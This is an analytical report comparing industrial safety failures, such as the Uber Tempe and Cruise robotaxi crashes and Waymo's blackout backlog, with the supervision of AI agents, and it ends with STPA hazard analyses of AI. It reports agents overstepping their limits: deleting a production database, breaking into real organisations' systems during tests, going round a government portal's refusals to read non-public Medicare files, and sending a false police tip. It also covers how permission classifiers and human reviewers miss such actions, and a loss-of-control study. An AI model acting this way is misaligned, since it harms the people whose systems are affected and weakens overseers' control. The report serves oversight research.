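On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

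Uber had assigned an operator to notice pedestrians in the road, and that safeguard failed. But the operator also lacked information that the car had. The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The designers hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for this.

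The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. By then, the woman was less than 4 metres away, and even the hardest braking the software allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gently in that situation.

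Uber relied on the operator to spot an emergency that the car had already detected but not reported. An alert at the start of the pause, 1.2 seconds before impact, might still have come too late. When the system had signalled about 19 minutes earlier that it was disengaging, the operator responded, but took three seconds to take control. According to the NTSB, an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

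The Volvo's own safety systems would probably have helped more. It came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies were concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

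Nobody was effectively checking whether the operator was paying attention. A camera faced the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever looked at this operator's. Until autumn 2017, each test car also carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber dropped this role after it installed a tablet that made taking notes easier. The second employee could also have seen a danger on the road, or a colleague looking at a phone. That safeguard was a by-product of the job and disappeared with it, as in the case of the attendant who both ran the pump and cleared the strainer.

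Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December with Volvo's braking left on and the one-second pause removed. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. The braking changes are probably the most valuable because they still work when both people in the car are distracted.

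### The car that moved off again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her roughly 6 metres.

Cruise (2024) commissioned and published an investigation by a law firm and a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, the consultancy that also studied the Californian sterilisation explosion. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and was more critical of the car's design.

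The car moved because its software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over to the edge of the road. An emergency stop would have kept it where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not treat the lane as a suitable place to stop. According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The pull-over was meant as a safeguard, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but it made the woman's injuries worse.

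The car could move without anyone's permission. Remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, so if connecting took the full five seconds, they had less than four seconds to make sense of a slightly delayed video. The car stopped because its software detected unusual wheel movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

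It is uncertain how much the remote staff understood. A Cruise employee interviewed them more than a week later. According to the notes, one saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car was "already pulling over to the side". Koopman concludes that they seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. They may have, but someone could see the car pulling over without realising that the woman was still underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. The law firm contacted both workers after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, but one declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

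Whatever the remote team knew didn't reach Cruise's managers that evening. The company initially classed the crash as minor, based on the remote team's description. Two short videos that the car sent to the remote centre didn't show the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, but was told to bring the phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, a Cruise director worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues.

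The remote staff could watch the car, but nobody had the job of confirming that the road around and under it was clear before it moved. The remote link was more useful eight minutes after the crash, when rescuers used it to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Koopman found no sign that Cruise had called the emergency services, but a bystander had already done so.

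Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, although a waiting car can block the road. People had already criticised Cruise for cars that stopped in traffic, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have encouraged its designers to get cars moving quickly. Waiting seems clearly better after a collision, because collisions are rare and moving can be disastrous. If cars also wait for help in common situations, the company needs enough staff to answer.

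California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not clearly told regulators about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

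### A power cut and a backlog

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes also request confirmation from a person that they should go.

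Remote assistance means helping a car from a distance without necessarily driving it. Waymo calls the workers who do this "fleet response" agents. Robotaxi companies around the world use remote staff, to varying degrees, to monitor and control vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion, though Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself. The company eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

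The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a much less favourable account in its summary of city supervisors' 2 March 2026 hearing. It says that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation.

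The figure of 1,500 may count stalls rather than separate cars, and Waymo's account gives no figure for stalled cars. The agency's summary doesn't include the number of human drivers who also blocked emergency vehicles that day, so it can't show whether the robotaxis did worse than ordinary traffic. But the two accounts agree on the main point. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests had delayed its remote assistance and its hotline for first responders.

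Unlike the Tempe car, these cars did request help. Each request may have been sensible, and an agent who answered one could have done everything correctly. The difficulty arose because hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adjusting them for its current scale. Neither account says whether anyone was responsible for checking that there were still enough agents for a large outage as the fleet grew.

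### Why ordinary staffing can fail suddenly

A small calculation shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented because Waymo has not disclosed the real ones. Suppose a company has 300 cars and 10 remote agents. On a normal day, each car drives an average of 60 minutes before it needs help, and an agent takes an average of one minute to handle each request. The agents receive about 5 requests a minute and can handle 10. If requests arrive at random, more than 95% of them get an immediate answer.

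During a power cut, the same cars need help every 15 minutes. At first they send about 20 requests a minute, twice what the agents can handle, so a queue forms. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still driving send only 10 requests a minute, which happens when 10 × 15 = 150 cars are driving. Of the 150 stopped cars, 10 are receiving help and 140 are waiting. The agents answer 10 requests a minute, so the average wait is 140 / 10 = 14 minutes.

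| Situation | Average driving time between requests | Agents | Average time to answer | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 60 minutes | 10 | 1 minute | Under 1 second | 5 |
| Power cut | 15 minutes | 10 | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 150 |
| Power cut, harder requests | 15 minutes | 10 | 2 minutes | 43 minutes | 225 |
| Power cut, more agents | 15 minutes | 20 | 1 minute | About 15 seconds | 23 |

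The third row may be the most realistic, because in a blackout an agent might have to look for police officers directing traffic or find a way round a jam, which would take longer than an ordinary check. Three-quarters of the cars would then be stopped, even though none had broken down and every agent was working constantly.

On a normal day, the company's managers would see agents idle about half the time and might conclude that they had too many. Average waiting times wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they stay close to zero until demand approaches the agents' capacity. Managers could learn more by asking how many cars one event could affect and how often each would then need help.

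To handle the surge, the company could keep extra agents on call or share agents with cities whose lights are still on. It could also treat a growing queue as a sign that an assumption has failed, and take cars off the road before they get stuck. With only 150 cars in service, the original 10 agents could just about keep up with one-minute requests. But somebody would need the authority to withdraw the cars early, when most are still moving and stopping the service looks like an overreaction.

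Another option is to make the cars send fewer requests. Waymo chose this after the blackout, with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the agents' load but also removes a human check at some intersections. If the software misreads an intersection, for example by missing a police officer's signal, nobody may be looking. Waymo would need to show that agents almost always confirmed what the car already planned to do in the kinds of requests it removed.

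### Remote assistance since the blackout

Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. In the invented example, answering requests by urgency instead of in order could cut the wait for a car blocking an ambulance from 14 minutes to almost nothing. Waymo would still need a way to identify that car, and first responders who tried to report one during the blackout also had to wait. In one case, according to the SFCTA, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city staff or emergency services.

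City officials and Waymo agreed that first responders had done too much of the work of moving stranded cars. Automation passes this kind of work back to people, and here some of them didn't work for the company. Officials said they expected Waymo to follow AB 1777, a state law on how driverless cars must interact with first responders, and to obey electronic boundaries that keep its cars away from emergency scenes. The city also plans to use a federal grant to develop shared procedures for major emergencies.

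Waymo's representatives would not say how many cars each remote operator supports, how long stalled cars had blocked the streets, or when the company would have more capacity. Outsiders can't judge whether Waymo's staffing would cope with another blackout without knowing how many cars each operator supports, how often cars send requests when traffic lights fail, and how long operators take to answer.

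Federal rules focus more on crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, according to Cruise's published investigation. These reports give regulators useful evidence about collisions, but they might not include a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it.

### How far do the safety records answer these concerns?

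Driverless cars could make roads safer overall, even if remote assistance sometimes fails, if they prevent many ordinary crashes. Supporters can point out that these failures happened on a few days, while the cars have driven millions of miles. Waymo says it has more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous experience and "a record of improving road safety". Its cars also got through thousands of dark intersections during the blackout. But Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't compare its cars with human drivers, and the mileage alone doesn't show that they make roads safer.

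Cruise's record before October 2023 also looked good. The company said the accident was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. But one injury over that distance is statistically compatible with a long-run rate from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. The record was too short to show how safe the cars were around pedestrians, and it gave no evidence of what a car would do with someone underneath it.

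Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the death in Tempe. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, which a manager could have read as a sign that the cars were driving well and other people were causing the trouble. The list of incidents didn't show how often operators were looking at their phones. Uber had recordings that could have shown this, and when it checked some of them between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

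## Do they appear where people supervise AI agents?

Yes, and some of these hazards have gone unnoticed for months. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as editing files or searching websites, instead of only answering questions. How closely anyone watches it depends on the setting. In ordinary use, the agent may have to wait for a person to approve each action. Employees at the laboratories that develop agents also use them for everyday work, sometimes with another program approving the actions. A laboratory testing or training an agent may run it many thousands of times with nobody reading along, and without some of the safeguards that customers get.

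### A database deleted in nine seconds

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS had given it a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers can try things out without affecting customers.

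The agent came across a mismatch in some login details and dealt with it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleled our production database”* reports that the agent used an access token it had found, and that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed such deletions.

PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. PocketOS therefore lost its backups along with its data, just as a low-level alarm fails if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the pump. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident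 database, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task. Both explanations can be true, but separate backups would also have protected PocketOS from a mistake by its own staff.

Of the agent cases here, this one comes closest to an unmonitored interaction. The token and the delete command worked as Railway designed them, and apparently no person or program was responsible for detecting that work on the staging copy could reach the live system. It is unclear whether anyone was approving the agent's commands one by one.

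The company had noticed the deletion by the next day, when Crane described it online. Quick detection is expected when a live service stops. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually got its data back. Most of the details come from Crane, and techyes warns that some come from the chatbot's own account of what it did, which may be wrong.

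### Near misses inside a laboratory

Anthropic's employees use its coding agent, Claude Code, mostly in "auto mode". A separate program, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those it judges to be destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company:

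- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website.
- In a long session, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of processes, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- When someone asked for read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

The second case would have been much like the pump restarting. The people running training jobs presumably didn't know that a colleague's agent was about to stop those jobs, and the colleague may not have known either. But here a program was set up to detect this, and it did so before the command ran.

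These are Anthropic's own examples of its product succeeding, and the company gives no matching list of harmful actions the classifier let through. Few Anthropic employees seem to check actions themselves. Willison, an independent blogger, quotes the company's staff as saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode".

### Tests that reached real companies

The classifier wasn't running in the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, it did. In six test runs, three models got into the real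 systems of three organisations. The most serious intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Apparently nobody was watching the tests as they ran. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time and checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It began a review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day Anthropic had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic then contacted the organisations, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

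One safeguard did work, but it belonged to the public code library where a model had published harmful software. The library's security system removed the software after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new software to check it for malware. The removal could have alerted Anthropic that its test had reached the real world, but apparently nobody made the connection.

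The instructions probably made things worse. A fitter told that the power is off may explain away the hum of a live motor. Similarly, one model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Another model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

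Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That view is fair for most of what happened, since the models were doing the task they had been given, but it is less convincing for the oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on anyway.

OpenAI detected its own problem sooner. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

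In a more recent case, in October 2026, a research company called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post by AndreyEx, recounts that Epoch spotted the activity before Trajectory Labs did and set up a channel for the agents to message its staff.

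### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use public statistics, but when the portal refused some of its requests, it found another way in and read files that weren't public. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during "internal training and evaluation".

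The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened next. It was already 19 June in Australia at the time of the breach:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has written up the incident | 54 |
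| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that anyone was watching the agent in June. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

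OpenAI presumably assumed that an agent looking for public statistics would read only public statistics. Services Australia may have assumed that a refusal would end the attempt, as it usually does with a human researcher, who might give up or phone the agency. Each assumption was reasonable enough that nobody set up a check on it.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The delay matters more than the small harm, because it would have been just as long if the files had been sensitive. OpenAI had not documented the breach until about two-thirds of the way through the 83 days before the email, and it spent the remaining days deciding what to say. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but now thinks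 it should have sent partial information sooner.

Slow disclosure seems to be common. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the reports fully gave the root cause. Public reports can't show how often these incidents happen, since they leave out those that nobody noticed or that companies kept quiet.

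*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) cites a survey by another security company, Salt Security, which found that almost half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. This figure is only a rough guide because it combines suspected and confirmed cases. Cross also reports that Anthropic disclosed further incidents on 9 October, including one in which its agents sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

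In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. They include a new regulator and compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of harm caused by AI, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The reporting rule would shorten the second part of the delay but do little about the first, because a company can't report harm it hasn't noticed.

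### Approving one action at a time

In ordinary use, the obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests, and takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. But the approval rate alone isn't enough to conclude that, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

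An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

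Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that the classifier stopped alone.

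Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers had no code or customers of their own to protect. A developer protecting their own database might read commands more carefully and would know better what each one could damage. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

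The classifier does much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 actions that were within it, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. It missed so many partly because it didn't monitor some of the agent's changes to files. The study used an older model and harder cases than Anthropic's experiment, so the two miss rates aren't comparable. But it found a gap that a user would overlook, since somebody who knows software is checking the agent will probably assume it checks everything.

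Many users don't approve each action. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. Without a classifier, these users would have no check on what the agent does.

People let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience, according to a study of millions of interactions by Anthropic in early 2026. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, according to jc-aiwiki. They may have swapped approving every step for watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Some of the increase in automatic approval may also come from people changing the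 settings to suit themselves, because Claude Code asks for approval by default. Anthropic's caveat about this appears in The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Stepping in works only if the person is watching when a problem occurs. The same study found that the median turn lasts 45 seconds, but that the longest had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

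Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to a hundred small ones. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. And a plan would have protected PocketOS only if it had mentioned deleting a volume, which the agent seems to have decided to do partway through the task.

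### Reviewing finished code

Another option is to let the agent work and have a person check the result. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how this checking changes over time by comparing the earlier and later reviews of 400 people. Each person had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

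The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier period and 36.8% in the later one. When Yu and colleagues ranked all the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The smaller increase is the safer figure, because the last tenth may come mostly from the busiest reviewers, who could have been more lenient from the start. Between the same two groups, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

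In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that people who had good reasons to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. That isn't quite right, because better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and reviewers who approve a change usually write fewer comments than those who reject it. The agents received updates during the study period, but the study didn't measure whether their code improved. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to a growing backlog.

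A better test would be to insert known defects into the code and check whether experienced reviewers still find them, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. Until someone runs that test, we can conclude from the study that reviewers approve more often as they gain experience, but not that they review less carefully.

### How far does the industrial comparison hold?

The closest match is the false belief that something is isolated. At the Western Australian mine, people thought two trucks were offline. Anthropic thought its test machines were offline, and PocketOS thought its staging work couldn't touch live data. Lockout guards against this error with a final check that the power is off. Anthropic's tests lacked an effective version of that check. Trying to reach the internet from each test machine would probably have exposed the mistake.

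Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks are separating their agents from critical systems, keeping passwords out of their reach and limiting how long they can run. These measures resemble lockout because, like a padlock on a pump, they don't depend on anyone predicting what the agent will try. They are less certain to work than a padlock that keeps a motor's power off, because software can have flaws that nobody knows about, like the one OpenAI's models used to get out of their test.

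The comparison is weaker on what it means for a system to work as designed. A control engineer can say exactly when the pump will start, but OpenAI's agent received a research question and chose its own steps, and no document listed which steps were correct. It is therefore unclear whether the agent was malfunctioning when it got into the portal. OpenAI says it didn't intend this, and the portal had a flaw, so the Medicare breach arguably falls outside the definition of an unmonitored interaction. But it is just as accurate to say that the agent did what it was set to do, which was to find the number. A mine can list the states in which people may approach a truck, but a company has no complete list of permitted actions to check an agent against. It can more easily limit what the agent can reach.

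Supervising AI agents differs from operating the Arkansas reactor more in the number of decisions than in speed. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the reactor's control rods moved for only 38 seconds, too briefly for the operators to work out why. In both cases, the useful time to intervene was beforehand. But the Arkansas procedure required one operator to change one setting, whereas Anthropic says a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day.

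Agents also leave far better records than most machines. After the near miss with the two trucks, WorkSafe WA could report that people held a false belief but not who held it. Anthropic could read its models' written reasoning step by step. It could also search the runs quickly, presumably by using software for most of the reading, since a person spending one minute on each of the 141,006 runs would need about 294 eight-hour days.

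But logs help only if someone reviews them. Anthropic's sat unreviewed for about three months, much as Uber's recordings of its test drivers did. Searching logs can also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. The affected organisations have only their own records, which at Services Australia had not alerted anyone.

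The most promising difference is that other software can monitor an agent all the time. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked as many commands late in a session as early on, while the testers' attention faded. The equivalent on a pump is the lid switch, which detects only whether the lid is open. A classifier can compare an action with what the user asked for, so it might catch a conflict that nobody listed in advance.

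It also creates a new handover, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user may have been doing something else for an hour, and gets control back just after the agent has tried several actions that the classifier blocked as risky. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is good advice for someone who knows which change is coming and what it could break, but someone who has already answered fifty requests that afternoon will probably approve it.

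## Can these hazard analyses be applied to supervised AI?

Yes, researchers have tried STPA and related methods on AI systems and found believable hazards, including some like those in the earlier cases. But the main published analyses of AI don't report that any of these hazards was later confirmed. The best practical evidence comes instead from Google's ordinary software, on which the company has used STPA for several years.

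### What Google found in its own software

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Google Maps running, use it to look for outages before they happen. The losses from an outage are usually money and users' trust rather than injuries.

One analysis covered a program that adjusts quotas, the limits on how much computing capacity each internal service may use. If a service regularly uses less than its quota, the program lowers the quota. In an article published by USENIX, a computing association, Google's engineers defined the unsafe control action as cutting a quota below what the service needs, and the constraint as preventing the program from doing so. They then asked how such a cut could still happen. They realised that the program might receive a usage figure that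 was too low, and would then make a harmful cut while working as designed.

This happened to a critical service in 2021. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a message that it was pending. The cut eventually took effect and caused a significant outage. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what seems to be the same case and adds that no engineer was monitoring the indicators of the coming change. The delay could protect the service only if someone used it to intervene, and Google hadn't assigned anyone to do that.

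The USENIX article doesn't say whether the analysis came before the outage, so the outage shows that the hazard was real but not that STPA predicted it. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) claim in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* that STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. That would show that STPA can predict such hazards, but they don't name any of the outages, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. If they are right, Google had weeks to fix each flaw and didn't do so in time.

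A system for showing road closures on Google Maps is a more detailed example. The program was going to compare the latest list of closures with the previous one and send only the differences to Maps. Suppose 25th Street closes, but the update fails to reach Maps. At the next comparison, both lists include 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and never resends the closure, and Maps keeps sending drivers down the closed street.

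Google's reviewers had already approved this design. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, Klein says an hour and a half of STPA with the developers revealed about three gaps. Thomas and colleagues report a final total of seven critical flaws, found in 26 hours of engineers' time.

Google fixed the flaws before any incident could confirm them. An incident is hardly necessary to confirm the road-closure flaw, because anyone can follow the program's logic and see that it never retries a failed update. Hazards that depend on people's beliefs are harder to check on paper. In a practice exercise, Klein and colleagues imagine two teams that share responsibility for alerts, each expecting the other to respond. A design document can't show whether real teams have these expectations.

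### A trail guide with 1,159 hazards

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help apply a modified version of STPA to a machine-learning chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups of people and organisations the assistant could affect, and 145 losses. From these they derived 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. GPT-4o could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2.

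Listing 50 hazards isn't evidence of a thorough analysis. One of them, the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system's performance, is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard under the STPA handbook's definition. Even the merged list is far longer than the handbook's figure of seven to ten hazards.

The most useful finding came when Hong and colleagues analysed their own remedy. They had added a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly, and an operator who received too many notifications might stop looking. They then added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month. Google's pending quota cut had the same problem, but Hong and colleagues found theirs at the design stage. Their design was only an illustration, though, and they don't report any later event that confirmed a hazard.

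### Two studies of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to sort its possible causes into a table. Each row links a control action, such as shutting down the AI, to a reason it might not happen or might not work. For example, the AI might have goals its designers didn't intend, and obey only commands that don't interfere with those goals. Human causes include a company that depends on the AI too heavily to turn it off, and managers who relax a precaution because there have been no accidents, though that may have been luck.

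An analyst can use the table's rows as prompts, much like the guide words in a HAZOP. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Many of the rows applied, but because the agency was imaginary, they couldn't check the hazards against real events. The table also covers only one simple arrangement, in which people control a system containing AI while it operates. It leaves out cases where a second controller acts on the same system, and many unmonitored interactions arise this way.

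*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) examines a more detailed case, an AI developer whose employees use its coding agent on the company's own software. The developer is a composite based on public documents from real companies. The paper compares STPA, FRAM and systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), in which the analyst takes a description of how an organisation intends to run a system and looks for missing responsibilities and feedback.

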